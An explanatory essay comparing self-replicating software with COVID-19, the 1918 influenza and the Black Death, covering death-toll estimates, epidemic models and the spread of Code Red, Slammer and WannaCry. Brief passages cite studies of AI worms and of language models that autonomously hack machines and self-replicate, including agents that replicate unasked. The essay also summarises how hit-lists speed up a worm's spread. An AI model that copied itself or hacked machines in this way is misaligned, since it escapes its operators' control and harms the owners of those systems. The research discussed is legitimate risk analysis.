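# Digital and Biological Pandemics Compared: Could Self-Replicating Software Do the Harm of COVID-19, the 1918 Influenza or the Black Death?

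## What is being compared, and how harm is measured

A pandemic is an outbreak of infectious disease that crosses borders and reaches a large part of the world's population. A digital pandemic would be a self-replicating program that spreads across much of the world's computers and does serious harm. In both, each new infection can cause more infections. But a pathogen can kill its host directly, while a program that ruins a computer kills only if someone's life depends on that computer. Whether software could do harm on the scale of COVID-19, the 1918 influenza or the Black Death therefore depends on how many people those diseases killed, which is less certain than the familiar totals suggest, and on how computer failures could cause deaths.

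### Viruses, worms and agents

A biological virus is genetic material in a small shell that enters a cell and makes it produce more copies of the virus. The infected body is called the host. The computer scientist Fred Cohen applied this idea to software almost unchanged. Cohen (1987) defined a computer virus as a program that infects other programs by altering them to include a "possibly evolved" copy of itself.

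Spafford (1994), in *Computer Viruses as Artificial Life*, distinguished a worm from a virus as a program that runs on its own, travels between machines across network connections and does not alter other programs. A worm's host is therefore the machine, not another program. News reports often call both viruses, but a classic virus spreads only when somebody runs an infected program or starts a computer from an infected disk, whereas a worm can spread without any human action.

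Spafford also divided a virus's code into two parts, and the same division applies to worms. One part spreads the program. The other, the payload, does whatever else its author wanted, from printing a message to erasing a disk. Some programs have no payload, and some delay it until a certain date or until they have made a certain number of copies. A worm can do damage even without a payload. The Internet Worm of November 1988 had none, but it copied itself out of control and clogged thousands of machines.

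An ordinary worm enters computers through software flaws that its author chose in advance. The technique or code that uses such a flaw is called an exploit, and a software update that removes the flaw, called a patch, keeps the worm from entering. *WannaCry*, which spread in 2017, was a worm of this type. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes an experimental AI worm, which uses a language model to decide how to enter each new machine. It ran the model on computers it had already taken over.

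To do this, a worm needs the model's weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained AI model and must be present wherever the model runs. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, but the file is large. A model with 27 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 54 billion bytes, while Spafford put a typical computer virus at 200 to 4,000 bytes. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, one expert said that copying a full language model "is not like copying a small worm across a network".

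A self-replicating agent is an AI system that sets up working copies of itself on other machines, by design or on its own initiative. The category overlaps with AI worms, and the most important difference is who decided on the copying. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) distinguishes agents that people release deliberately from agents that start replicating unasked, and notes that the second case faces additional barriers.

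Epidemiologists measure contagiousness with the reproduction number, R0, which is the average number of new infections that one infected host causes when every other host is susceptible. An outbreak grows if R0 is above one and dies out if it is below one. R0 does not measure harm, and a highly contagious infection can be trivial.

### Where the analogy comes from

In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann worked on the theory of automata that could build copies of themselves. According to Scientific American, employees of Bell Labs later turned the idea into a game in which two programmers released software "organisms" that competed for control of a computer.

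The terms "virus" and "worm" both come from fiction. Spafford credits the first use of "virus" for unwanted code to David Gerrold's stories of the early 1970s, although the SANS Internet Storm Center's *Computer viruses are celebrating their 40th birthday (well, 54th, really)* traces it to a 1970 story by Gregory Benford. "Worm" comes from the tapeworms in John Brunner's 1975 novel *The Shockwave Rider*. John Shoch and Jon Hupp of the Xerox research center in Palo Alto remembered the book when they wrote programs that moved around their local network, and in 1982 they described the first computer worms, which did useful work by delivering mail and shutting down idle workstations.

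*Experiments with Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1984) dates the conception of "the first virus" to November 3, 1983, and credits the name to Len Adleman, Cohen's adviser, although Spafford lists earlier viruses on Apple II computers, from 1980 on. Cohen hid a virus in a new program for displaying files and announced the program on the system's bulletin board. In each of five trials, the attacker gained every privilege on the system in under an hour, once in under five minutes. Cohen then measured who shared programs with whom on another system and found that a few users accounted for most of the sharing, so protecting them would slow a virus greatly. Cohen added that protecting a few "social" individuals might also slow biological diseases.

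During the first months of COVID-19, Davis (2020) turned the analogy into a forecast in *What the COVID-19 pandemic teaches us about cybersecurity*, written for the World Economic Forum. Davis called a cyber pandemic "probably as inevitable as a future disease pandemic" and described what a "cyber-COVID" might look like. Of the infected systems, 30 percent would show no symptoms and pass the infection on, half would keep running badly, 15 percent would lose all their data and 5 percent would never work again. Davis expected the economic damage to match or exceed that of the coronavirus. The scenario includes damage to devices and financial losses but no deaths. Even if all its numbers were right, it would leave open whether a digital pandemic could resemble a biological one in deaths, which are what people remember biological pandemics for.

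### The parts of a death toll

A pandemic's deaths break down as follows:

deaths = population × share infected × infection fatality rate + indirect deaths

The infection fatality rate is the share of infected people who die of the infection. It is lower than the case fatality rate, which divides deaths by the number of people who were visibly ill or were diagnosed, and so leaves out mild infections. Indirect deaths are those the outbreak causes without infecting the person who dies, for example when a hospital is too full to treat a heart attack.

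Counting the two kinds separately is hard, so demographers often estimate excess deaths instead, which are deaths above the number expected had the event not happened. If 140 people die in a country where 100 deaths were expected, the excess is 40, whatever causes the death certificates list. The method needs only a count of all deaths and a believable estimate of the expected number.

Computer worms don't infect people, so any deaths they cause are indirect. A formula for those deaths has to replace the infection and fatality rates with something like the share of people cut off from a service they need, multiplied by the share of those who die for lack of it. Excess deaths still work as a measure for large events, because they would include a patient who died when a hospital's computers stopped. In a smaller event, a few hundred additional deaths would be indistinguishable from ordinary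 month-to-month variation.

### COVID-19

The World Health Organization's estimate of excess deaths is the usual reference for COVID-19. In *The WHO estimates of excess mortality associated with the COVID-19 pandemic*, Msemburi, Karlinsky and colleagues (2022) put the total for 2020 and 2021 at 14.83 million, with a 95 percent interval of 13.23 to 16.58 million. (*Force majeure impact on citizen science* quotes another WHO figure, 14.91 million.) The 14.83 million estimate is 2.74 times the 5.42 million COVID-19 deaths officially reported for those two years.

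A model produced a good part of that total. Only 100 countries had national death counts for each month, and in the WHO's Africa region only 6 of 47 did. For most of the others, the team predicted deaths using factors such as the share of tests that came back positive, the strictness of lockdowns, temperature and past rates of heart disease. Even where records are good, excess deaths are uncertain because the baseline is an estimate. For Germany, the standard procedure gave 195,000 excess deaths, but the team lowered this to 122,000 after noticing that an adjustment to earlier years' data had made the expected number of deaths too low.

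Later work has changed the total only a little. *Global age-sex-specific mortality, life expectancy, and population estimates in 204 countries* gives 5.89 million excess deaths for 2020 and 9.97 million for 2021, a total of 15.86 million, which is within the WHO's interval. Both counts stop at the end of 2021, so they leave out later deaths from the disease.

The factors in the formula come from *Estimating global, regional, and national daily and cumulative infections with SARS-CoV-2* (Barber, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022), which combines reported cases, hospital admissions, deaths and antibody surveys. It estimates that by November 14, 2021, 3.39 billion people, or 43.9 percent of the world, had caught the virus at least once, and 15.1 million had died of COVID-19 (with an interval of 11.2 to 20.2 million). Its infection fatality rate of 0.4 percent is based on all 3.80 billion infections,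 including repeat infections. The rate per infected person is about 0.45 percent, and multiplying 7.7 billion × 0.439 × 0.0045 gives roughly 15 million deaths.

This estimate of direct deaths is slightly above the WHO's estimate of all excess deaths, which leaves nothing for indirect deaths. The two estimates come from different models with wide margins of error, so the difference between them is not a usable estimate of indirect deaths. The net number of indirect deaths can also be negative. In seven countries and territories, including Japan and New Zealand, fewer people died over the two years than expected from past trends, perhaps because measures against the virus prevented other deaths.

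A single worldwide fatality rate also hides large differences by age and country. *Variation in the COVID-19 infection–fatality ratio by age, time, and geography* (2022) puts the rate before vaccines at 0.0023 percent at age 7, about 1 percent at age 60 and 20 percent at age 90. The rate differed more than thirtyfold between countries, largely because some populations are older. The median country's rate fell from 0.466 to 0.314 percent between April 2020 and January 2021, which suggests that treatment improved. *Estimates of global SARS-CoV-2 infection exposure, infection morbidity, and infection mortality rates* gives a much lower global rate, about 0.11 percent, and estimates that 12.56 percent of the world had caught the virus by the end of 2020. This lower rate is hard to believe, because together those figures imply about a million deaths in 2020, while the WHO estimates 4.47 million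 excess deaths for that year.

### The 1918 influenza

Estimates of deaths from the 1918 influenza differ almost sixfold. In the 1920s Edwin Jordan estimated 21.5 million, and in 1991 David Patterson and Gerald Pyle estimated 24.7 to 39.3 million. In *Updating the Accounts* (2002), Johnson and Mueller raised the figure to about 50 million and warned that the true number might be twice that, which is the source of the often-repeated 100 million. They compiled national studies, some based on excess deaths and others on extrapolation from the parts of a country that had records. Their totals for Africa, the Americas, Asia and Europe add up to between 32 and 42 million, and the increase to 50 million is presumably an allowance for unregistered deaths.

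In *Reassessing the global mortality burden of the 1918 influenza pandemic*, Spreeuwenberg, Kroneman and Paget (2018) estimated the worldwide death toll indirectly from death records for 13 countries and British India. Nivel, their Dutch research institute, announced the result in *The 1918 influenza pandemic resulted in less than 20 million global deaths* (2018). It reported 15 million deaths in 1918 and 2.5 million in 1919, and called anything above 25 million "not realistic".

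These estimates cannot both be roughly right, because Johnson and Mueller list 18.5 million deaths for India alone, more than Spreeuwenberg and colleagues find in the entire world. Most of the dispute is about Asia, where registration was poor, and Japan shows how much an estimate can depend on the method. Death records there yield between 257,000 and 481,000 deaths. Chandra (2013), in *Deaths Associated with Influenza Pandemic of 1918–19, Japan*, instead used population counts by prefecture and found a loss of about 2 million people. If registers elsewhere in Asia missed deaths on that scale, a total based on registers is far too low. But the population loss may overstate deaths, since it may also include people who moved away and children who were never born. Fifty million deaths is a reasonable middle estimate, though nobody has ruled out the low estimate of 17.5 million.

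The infection fatality rate for 1918 is less reliable. Taubenberger and Morens (2006), in *1918 Influenza*, write that about 500 million people, a third of the world, fell visibly ill, that more than 2.5 percent of cases died, and that the toll was about 50 million. Many later writers repeat these numbers, but 2.5 percent of 500 million is 12.5 million. Fifty million deaths would mean that one in ten of the sick died. The number of infections is also uncertain, because many may have gone unnoticed. *Reviewing the History of Pandemic Influenza* estimates that over half the world was infected, and Humphreys (2018), in *The influenza of 1918*, writes that the virus infected nearly everyone alive, though only a third became ill.

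If all 1.8 billion people alive at the time caught the 1918 influenza, 50 million deaths would mean an infection fatality rate of 2.8 percent, and 17.5 million would mean 1 percent. If only half caught it, 50 million deaths would mean 5.6 percent. All of these rates are higher than COVID-19's, and the 1918 virus, unlike COVID-19, killed young adults at a high rate.

### The Black Death

Nobody knows either factor for the Black Death, and historians dispute even their product. The plague bacterium, *Yersinia pestis*, reached Mediterranean Europe in 1347 and had spread through the continent by 1352. Modern estimates of the share of Europeans it killed commonly range from 30 to 60 percent.

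*Palaeoecological data indicates land-use changes across Europe linked to spatial heterogeneity* (Izdebski, Guzowski and colleagues, 2022) explains where estimates of Black Death deaths come from. Nineteenth-century historians used chronicles to estimate that 25 percent or more of the population died. In the twentieth century, others studied administrative records from parts of England, France, Italy and the Netherlands, and some found losses of half the population or more. Historians then applied these results to places with little or no evidence of their own, such as Bohemia and Finland, which produced the total of about 50 million deaths. Many of the records concern towns, although at least three-quarters of the people in every region lived in the countryside.

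The team tested the 50 percent figure with pollen. Before machinery, growing grain took many workers, so a region that lost half its people should have grown much less of it, and trees should have spread into the abandoned fields. The researchers collected 1,634 samples from 261 lakes and wetlands in 19 present-day countries and compared the century before the plague with the century after it in 21 regions. Cereal pollen fell sharply in parts of Scandinavia, France, western Germany, Greece and central Italy. In much of central and eastern Europe, in Ireland and in parts of Iberia, farming held steady or expanded. The researchers also checked the pollen trends in Sweden and Poland against payments of a tax to the pope, and the two agreed.

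The pollen data are good evidence against a uniform loss of half the population everywhere, but they don't provide a better total because they cannot yet be converted into numbers of people. Central and northern England and the Low Countries, which have some of the best written records, had too few usable sites to include. The period studied also covers later waves of plague, which may have caused some of the decline. A toll toward the lower end of 30 to 60 percent looks more plausible than it did before 2022, but the uncertainty is still a factor of two.

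Using the formula requires guesswork. If the plague killed 60 percent of the people it infected, then a death toll of 30 percent of Europeans means half of them caught it, and a toll of 60 percent means all of them did.

### Three bars for today's population

Comparing raw death tolls across centuries is misleading because the world's population has grown. Dividing each toll by the world population at the time and multiplying by today's 8.2 billion makes the tolls comparable. The middle estimate for the 1918 influenza is 50 million deaths among 1.8 billion people, or 2.8 percent, which is equivalent to about 230 million deaths today.

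| Pandemic and estimate | Deaths | Population at the time | Share killed | Same share of 8.2 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| COVID-19, 2020–21 | 14.8 million | 7.8 billion | 0.19% | 16 million |
| 1918 influenza, low | 17.5 million | 1.8 billion | 1.0% | 80 million |
| 1918 influenza, middle | 50 million | 1.8 billion | 2.8% | 230 million |
| 1918 influenza, high | 100 million | 1.8 billion | 5.6% | 460 million |
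| Black Death, 30% of Europe | 30 million | 100 million (Europe) | 30% | 2.5 billion |
| Black Death, 60% of Europe | 60 million | 100 million (Europe) | 60% | 4.9 billion |

The rows for the Black Death are the least reliable because they extrapolate Europe's losses to the whole world, and the pollen study shows that losses in one part of Europe can't be extrapolated even to the rest of Europe. Counting only the European deaths, as a share of a world population of very roughly 400 million, would give the equivalent of 600 million to 1.2 billion deaths today.

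None of these figures is a forecast of what the same germ would do now. Christopher Murray and colleagues estimated that the 1918 virus would kill 62 million people if it returned (CIDRAP, *Study: 1918-like pandemic now would kill 62 million*). They started from excess deaths in 27 countries, 24 US states and nine Indian provinces, according to NEJM Clinician, and assumed that richer populations have lower death rates. The epidemiologist Neil Ferguson called the resulting threefold drop in mortality in developed countries "perhaps a rather optimistic conclusion". The scaled figure of 230 million is the number of deaths that would be as great a loss to the world now as the 1918 influenza was to the world then.

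"Comparable to a pandemic" can thus mean death tolls that differ more than a hundredfold. COVID-19's bar is one death per 500 people, or 16 million deaths. The WHO's figures imply about 56 million expected deaths in an ordinary year, so this is less than four months' worth, though the pandemic's deaths were spread over two years. The middle bar for 1918 is one death per 36 people, or four years' worth of ordinary deaths, and most of the influenza's victims died within four months in the autumn of 1918. The Black Death's bar is at least three deaths per ten people, or at least 44 years' worth of ordinary deaths.

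Davis imagined an infection that reaches a billion devices. For a worm of that size to match COVID-19, one person would have to die for about every 60 infected machines. Matching the 1918 influenza would take one death for every four machines, and matching the Black Death would take two to five deaths per machine. The Black Death's toll is hard to imagine unless the failure also cut whole populations off from food, water or heat.

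## How fast each spreads

Thirty doublings turn one infection into a billion, the number of devices in Davis's scenario. Infections with Slammer, a worm that spread in January 2003, doubled every few seconds, while COVID-19 and 1918 influenza infections doubled every few days. The same equations describe all three, and most of the difference in speed comes from how an infected host reaches the next one.

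### Growth, recovery and R0

In the simplest model, hosts that catch the infection keep it. Call the share of hosts already infected *a*, and let *K* be the number of others that one infected host infects per hour at the very start, when every other host is susceptible. Later on, a share *a* of its contacts already have the infection, so it infects only K × (1 − a) others per hour. Multiplying by the share of hosts that are doing the infecting gives the growth of the whole outbreak:

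da/dt = K × a × (1 − a)

While *a* is small, the last factor is close to one and growth is exponential, with a doubling time of 0.69/K (0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2). If each host infects two others an hour, the number of infections doubles every 21 minutes. One might expect 30 minutes, but newly infected hosts start infecting others at once. When half the hosts have the infection, each one infects others at half the original rate, and at 90 percent the rate is down to a tenth. The result is an S-shaped curve, the logistic curve, in which T is the time when half the hosts have the infection:

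a = e^(K(t − T)) / (1 + e^(K(t − T)))

Leaving out recovery is reasonable only if hosts recover much more slowly than they infect others, as Pastor-Satorras, Castellano and colleagues (2014), in *Epidemic processes in complex networks*, point out. To include it, let β be the rate at which an infected host infects others when all of them are susceptible (the same quantity as K), and μ the rate at which infected hosts recover. An infection then lasts 1/μ on average, and R0 is the infection rate multiplied by that duration:

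R0 = β × (1/μ) = β/μ

What happens next depends on whether recovery brings immunity. In the SIR model (susceptible, infected, recovered) it does, and the third group also includes hosts that have died. With *s*, *i* and *r* for the three shares:

ds/dt = −β × s × i

di/dt = β × s × i − μ × i

dr/dt = μ × i

The number of infected hosts grows as long as β × *s* is larger than μ, or equivalently, while *s* is above 1/R0. With an R0 of 2, the outbreak peaks when half the population is still susceptible. New infections continue as the outbreak declines, and by the end, about 80 percent of the population has been infected.

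In the SIS model, recovered hosts become susceptible again, so *s* is always 1 − i:

di/dt = β × i × (1 − i) − μ × i

The infection can persist at a steady level where new infections balance recoveries. This happens when β × (1 − i) = μ, so the infected share is 1 − 1/R0. That is half of all hosts for an R0 of 2 and 80 percent for an R0 of 5.

Software can follow either pattern. The Code Red worm of 2001 stayed only in a machine's working memory, so restarting the machine removed the worm but left the flaw open, and the machine could be reinfected immediately, as in the SIS model. Installing the patch made the machine immune, as in the SIR model. Both models assume large populations that mix at random. When only a few hosts are infected, chance also matters. In the simplest version of the theory, an outbreak that starts from a single infection with an R0 of 2 dies out half the time.

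Early in an outbreak, both models give a doubling time of 0.69/(β − μ). If D is the average duration of an infection, this equals:

doubling time = 0.69 × D / (R0 − 1)

Two infections with the same R0 can therefore spread at very different speeds. Early estimates of R0 for COVID-19 were mostly between 2 and 3, though a few were close to 6, and estimated doubling times ranged from about two and a half days to a week. Case counts in early 2020 were a poor basis for these estimates because testing was expanding while the virus spread. Most estimates of R0 for the 1918 influenza were between 1.5 and 3. Influenza passes quickly between people, so even an R0 of 2 with four infectious days gives a doubling time of 2.8 days. For COVID-19, an R0 of 2.5 with seven infectious days gives 3.2 days, so three days is a fair round number for both.

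### How a worm finds its next host

The infection rate β is the number of contacts per day multiplied by the chance that a contact passes on the infection. For a respiratory virus, a contact usually means two people sharing air. An infected person can share air with perhaps a few dozen people a day, nearly all of them in one town, and the virus crosses an ocean only when a traveler carries it.

A worm needs only a network address to reach a machine, and that address is a number. IPv4, the older and still common internet address system, has about 4.3 billion addresses. A worm that scans at random generates numbers in this range and tries to infect any machine that responds. It can reach a machine on another continent as easily as one next door. Nearly all attempts fail. The infection rate is the number of attempts per hour multiplied by the share of addresses that lead to a vulnerable machine.

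*How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time* (Staniford, Paxson and Weaver, 2002) simulates a worm on an internet with 300,000 vulnerable machines. Each copy makes 10 attempts per second, or 36,000 an hour. About one address in 14,000 belongs to a vulnerable machine, so by this formula each copy should infect 2.5 machines an hour at first. The simulation gave 2.6. By the same formula, a random scanner spreads faster when more machines have the flaw, because more of its guesses succeed.

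Code Red shows how much a worm's speed depends on which machines its copies contact. In the first version, every copy tried the same lists of addresses, so new copies retried machines that earlier copies had already tried. According to Staniford and colleagues, this version grew only linearly and never infected many machines. A second version had almost the same code and used the same flaw, but each copy generated its own random addresses, and the worm grew exponentially.

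A worm that scans at random starts slowly, because the first few copies must find targets one at a time. Going from one machine to 10,000 takes 13 of the 18 doublings needed to reach 300,000. Staniford and colleagues examined how much faster a worm would spread if the attacker prepared a list of likely targets in advance. In their simulations with 300,000 vulnerable machines, a worm making 100 attempts per second took just under an hour to infect nearly all of them. With a starting list of 10,000 addresses, and with copies that avoided scanning the same addresses, it took about 15 minutes. They estimated on paper that a worm starting with a list of almost every target would take less than 30 seconds, though they conceded that congestion among the copies would be difficult to analyze.

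Diseases have no equivalent of a complete target list, although a virus that travelers carry to many cities at once also skips part of the slow start. Firewalls slow worms by blocking many attempts from outside, and the newer address system, IPv6, has so many addresses that random guesses almost never find a machine. Larger worms also take longer to copy. At 20 megabits per second, a home connection takes six hours to upload one copy of a 54-gigabyte AI model, so self-replicating agents that spread between home devices might take days to double in number.

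### Code Red and Slammer

The second version of Code Red began to spread at about 10:00 UTC on July 19, 2001, through a flaw in Microsoft's web server software. Moore and Shannon (2001), in *The Spread of the Code-Red Worm (CRv2)*, tracked it by monitoring a large block of unused internet addresses. Nobody has a legitimate reason to contact such addresses, so any machine that did was probably infected. The number of infected machines grew exponentially from 11:00 to 16:30, and at its peak the worm infected more than 2,000 new machines a minute. It infected 359,104 machines in under 14 hours. It stopped spreading at midnight because its author had programmed it to. Growth was already slowing by then, partly because the worm was running out of vulnerable machines and partly because people had repaired or disconnected some of them.

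Staniford and colleagues fitted the logistic curve to the number of attempts that one site received per hour and found that each copy infected about 1.8 machines an hour at the start. Moore, Shannon and Brown, in *Code-Red*, fitted it to the count of infected addresses and got 1.6. The two measurements agree fairly well with each other and with a model that has only one parameter for speed.

The worm became active again on August 1, after many owners had installed the patch. This time Staniford and colleagues found an infection rate of only 0.7 per hour, and inferred that people had fixed slightly more than half of the vulnerable machines. Moore, Shannon and Brown counted about 275,000 infected addresses by the end of that day, only 23 percent fewer than in July. The two results are hard to reconcile, but machines that change their address can inflate a count of addresses, so the true drop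 may have been larger. Either way, patching left fewer machines to infect and slowed the worm's spread among the rest.

Slammer, also known as Sapphire, was much faster. It appeared shortly before 05:30 UTC on January 25, 2003, and used a flaw in Microsoft's database software. In *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) estimated that infections doubled every 8.5 seconds in the first minute and that the worm reached more than 90 percent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. They recorded 74,856 infected addresses but thought the true number was larger, because errors in the worm's random number generator hid some machines from their monitors.

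Both worms scanned at random, but Slammer spread faster because each attempt took less time. Code Red had to contact a machine and wait for a reply before sending its code, and each copy made roughly 11 attempts per second. Slammer was 376 bytes long and fitted into a single packet that needed no reply, so a copy could send packets as fast as its connection allowed. Early on, each copy sent an average of about 4,000 packets per second, and the fastest machine observed sent 26,000.

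After about three minutes, Slammer was making 55 million infection attempts per second across the internet. Its growth then fell below the logistic curve because its own traffic had filled many of its connections, though there were still machines left to infect. This congestion also caused the damage, since the worm had no destructive payload. Moore and colleagues list canceled flights, failed cash machines and interference with elections among the consequences.

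The published doubling times, 8.5 seconds for Slammer and 37 minutes for Code Red, look slightly too long. Moore and colleagues estimated that each copy of Slammer infected about seven machines a minute, or one every 8.6 seconds. The number of infected machines doubles sooner than that because each victim starts scanning at once, and the logistic model gives a doubling time of 5.9 seconds. For Code Red, a rate of 1.6 infections per copy per hour gives 26 minutes instead of 37. The correction is negligible beside the 30,000-fold gap between Slammer and a disease that doubles every three days.

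R0 is a poor measure for comparing worms with diseases because it depends on how long a host remains infectious. With an unlimited supply of vulnerable machines, a machine infected with Slammer would have infected about 420 others in one hour and 4,200 in ten, so its R0 would have depended mostly on when it was shut down or disconnected. Slammer's outbreak was nearly complete before anyone could disconnect the infected machines.

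### When contacts follow a network

Code Red and Slammer could try any address, so random mixing described them well. Most earlier computer viruses traveled on floppy disks or in files that people exchanged, and spread much more slowly. *Computer Viruses* (White, Kephart and Chess, 1995) drew on six years of incident records from several hundred thousand PCs, mostly at large companies. Thousands of PC viruses existed at the time, but fewer than 10 percent had turned up in a real incident. The successful ones took months or years to become widespread, and even the most common infected only a small percentage of machines.

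Jeffrey Kephart and Steve White of IBM had offered an explanation in 1991. *Computer Virus Propagation Models*, by Serazzi and Zanero, describes how Kephart and White placed the SIS model on a network, so that each machine could infect only the machines it was linked to. The links had a direction, because software flows more from distributors to users than the other way. The fewer links each machine had, the more slowly a virus spread and the more likely it was to die out early.

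In a local network, two machines that exchange files with a third are likely to exchange files with each other. A virus in such a cluster often reaches machines that already have it, and only the machines at the edge of the cluster can infect new ones, so growth can be roughly linear. *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* (1993) attributes the slow spread of real viruses to local exchange. It attributes the failure of many others to an infection rate below the epidemic threshold, the lowest rate at which an infection can sustain itself.

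White and colleagues simulated a virus spreading among 100 machines, with infection rates above and below the threshold. When the infection rate was five times the cure rate, the virus spread and then leveled off; by the SIS formula, that level is about 80 machines. The virus infected a few machines and then died out when the infection rate was 10 percent below the cure rate.

In *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks* (2001), Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani studied records of 814 computer viruses from 1996 to 2000. Antivirus software usually became available within days or weeks of a virus's first appearance, yet viruses typically lasted 6 to 14 months, depending on their type, while infecting only a tiny share of computers. In the standard model, an infection can persist at such a low level only if R0 is barely above one, and it would be a strange coincidence if that were true of every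 successful virus.

Their answer was that a few machines have far more links than the rest. In what network researchers call a scale-free network, the number of nodes with *k* links falls off as a power of *k*, slowly enough that some nodes have enormous numbers of links. Such a hub is more likely to catch an infection, because it has more neighbors to catch it from, and it then passes the infection to more neighbors. The number of links counts twice, so the threshold depends on the average of its square. If λ is the infection rate per link divided by the recovery rate, the infection persists when λ exceeds:

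threshold = (average of k) / (average of k²)

If every node has four links, the threshold is 4/16, or 0.25. If instead 99 percent of nodes have three links and 1 percent have 103, the average is still four, but the average of the squares rises to 115 and the threshold drops to 0.035, about a seventh as high. In an infinitely large scale-free network, the average of the squares is infinite and the threshold is zero, so an infection can persist however weakly it spreads.

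The infection persists at a very low level, which fits the virus records. In the network that Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani simulated, nodes had six links on average, and the infected share was about 2 × e^(−1/(3λ)), where λ is the spreading rate. At λ = 0.05, that is 0.25 percent of nodes. If every node had exactly six links, λ would have to exceed 0.17 for the infection to persist, so at 0.05 it would die out.

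Real networks are finite, which limits how many links their largest hub can have. The same two researchers calculated in *Epidemic dynamics in finite size scale-free networks* that this limit restores an epidemic threshold, though it can be low. For one type of scale-free network with about 10,000 nodes, the threshold was close to a tenth of that in a uniform network with the same average number of links.

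Scale-free networks are also not a special class in this respect. *Thresholds for epidemic spreading in networks* (2010) finds that in random networks whose links follow a power law, the SIS threshold goes to zero whenever the largest hub keeps growing with the network, even if the average squared number of links per node stays finite. In the SIR model, where recovered nodes become immune, the threshold can stay above zero in those cases. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2008), in *Finite epidemic thresholds in fractal scale-free 'large-world' networks*, constructed a scale-free network that does have a threshold because of how its nodes connect to one another. Van Mieghem, Omic and Kooij (2009), in *Virus Spread in Networks*, derived the threshold from the complete pattern of links. They argued that many other large networks are just as exposed, and so questioned the rush to design special protection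 for scale-free ones.

The result matters less for a digital pandemic than its fame suggests. It explains how weak infections survive, but a worm that did serious harm worldwide would have to be far above any threshold. Scanning worms also don't depend on existing links between people or machines. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani noted that nobody had observed a computer virus growing exponentially in the wild, but Code Red did so a few months after they published. Hubs remain important for infections that follow existing links, such as email viruses and sexually transmitted diseases.

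### Twenty doublings

Twenty doublings turn one infection into 1,048,576. That takes less than three minutes at Slammer's published rate and 60 days at a doubling time of three days.

| Infection | Doubling time | Twenty doublings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Slammer, 2003 | 8.5 seconds | 2 minutes 50 seconds |
| Code Red, 2001 | 37 minutes | 12 hours 20 minutes |
| 1918 influenza | about 3 days | about 60 days |
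| COVID-19, early 2020 | 2.5 to 7 days | 50 to 140 days |

Neither worm completed twenty doublings. Slammer ran out of vulnerable machines after about sixteen and Code Red after about eighteen.

Suppose someone notices each outbreak at 1,000 infections, which leaves ten doublings before it reaches a million. If each doubling takes three days, a government has a month to close schools, trace contacts and set up hospital beds. At Slammer's doubling time, it has 85 seconds. Many network operators were blocking Slammer's traffic within an hour. This relieved the congestion but didn't limit the number of infected machines, because the worm had already reached almost all the machines it would infect. Moore and colleagues concluded that defenses against such worms have to be automatic.

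The harm an outbreak can do also depends on how many hosts are susceptible, and spreading faster does not increase that number. In the SIR model, doubling both the infection rate and the recovery rate makes the epidemic run twice as fast but does not change R0 or the share of hosts infected by the end. Slammer spread more than 200 times as fast as Code Red but had only about a fifth as many recorded infections.

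Speed does affect how much of the pool an infection reaches before patches or vaccines can shrink it. Owners had eleven days to patch their machines between Code Red's two outbreaks, and the first COVID-19 vaccines arrived within a year, before most of the world had caught the virus. Slammer spread too fast for owners to patch during the outbreak. If a billion machines had shared its flaw and the networks had carried the traffic, going from a million infections to a billion would have taken ten more doublings, or another minute and a half.

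## How many hosts can be infected

Slammer infected about 75,000 machines and Code Red about 360,000. Both then ran short of vulnerable machines, although the world had several hundred million computers. COVID-19 infected more than three billion people in two years, and billions more people could still be infected. Part of the reason is that people vary far less in their susceptibility to a given virus than computers do to a given worm.

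### Susceptible people and susceptible machines

A respiratory virus enters a cell by attaching to a molecule on the cell's surface. The virus that causes COVID-19 attaches to a protein called ACE2, which everyone has. Protection against a virus comes mostly from earlier exposure to it or a closely related one, so almost everyone is susceptible to a new virus. In late 2019, that meant nearly 7.7 billion people. In 1918, some older people may have had immunity from catching a similar influenza in childhood, but most of the 1.8 billion people then alive did not.

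An exploit works only against particular versions of a particular program, so a machine that runs something else is immune from the start. A vulnerable machine is also safe if the worm can't reach it, for example because a firewall blocks the connection.

The 2017 worm WannaCry infected only a small fraction of the world's computers. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), a report for the research organization GovAI, estimates that the world has about 2 billion computers. Around 1.5 billion people used Windows in 2016. WannaCry's exploit worked on Windows 8 and older versions, which ran on some 400 million machines. Owners had already patched many of those, and firewalls protected others. The worm infected about 230,000 machines, or one in 1,700 of those with a susceptible version, before a researcher stopped it.

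The figure of 400 million is probably too low. Microsoft said in May 2017 that Windows 10 was running on 500 million devices, which would leave about a billion on older versions of Windows. The total of 2 billion computers comes from a single web page, so shares of "the world's computers" are rough, and they would be much smaller if phones were counted.

### The monoculture argument

A software monoculture is a population of machines so alike that one flaw exposes most of them. The term comes from farming, where it means a crop of a single variety. *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) argued that the dominance of Microsoft's products had created a monoculture that made everyone less secure. Geer based his case partly on ecology, writing in *Monopoly Considered Harmful* (2003) that the richest ecosystems are the most diverse and that monocultures need ever more energy and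 fertilizer.

The equations for a scanning worm partly support the argument. If half the machines that Code Red could enter had run a different company's web server, the worm could have infected only half as many. It would also have spread half as fast at the start, doubling every 46 minutes instead of every 23. But it would still have spread through the other half within a day.

Bruce Schneier, one of Geer's co-authors, later questioned their argument about software monocultures. The standard example of a monoculture is the Irish potato, a single variety that one disease destroyed in the 1840s. In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*, Schneier (2010) objected that computers are never as alike as those potatoes, because two machines with the same operating system can have different firewalls, antivirus programs, settings and patches. He pointed to the Storm worm of 2007, which infected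 between 1 and 10 million of more than a billion possible targets.

Storm is a weak example because it spread by email and relied on tricking people. Many machines probably were not infected because nobody opened the message, so we can infer little about how much their software differed.

Schneier also objects to the proposed remedy of running more than one system. Running two systems takes more expertise than running one, and a single system run by experts may be safer than two run by less skilled people. Two systems also provide very little diversity compared with the hundreds of potato varieties grown in South America. An attacker who needs only one way into a network has more possible ways in if the network contains several kinds of machine. Some uniformity is also unavoidable, since computers have to share standards to communicate.

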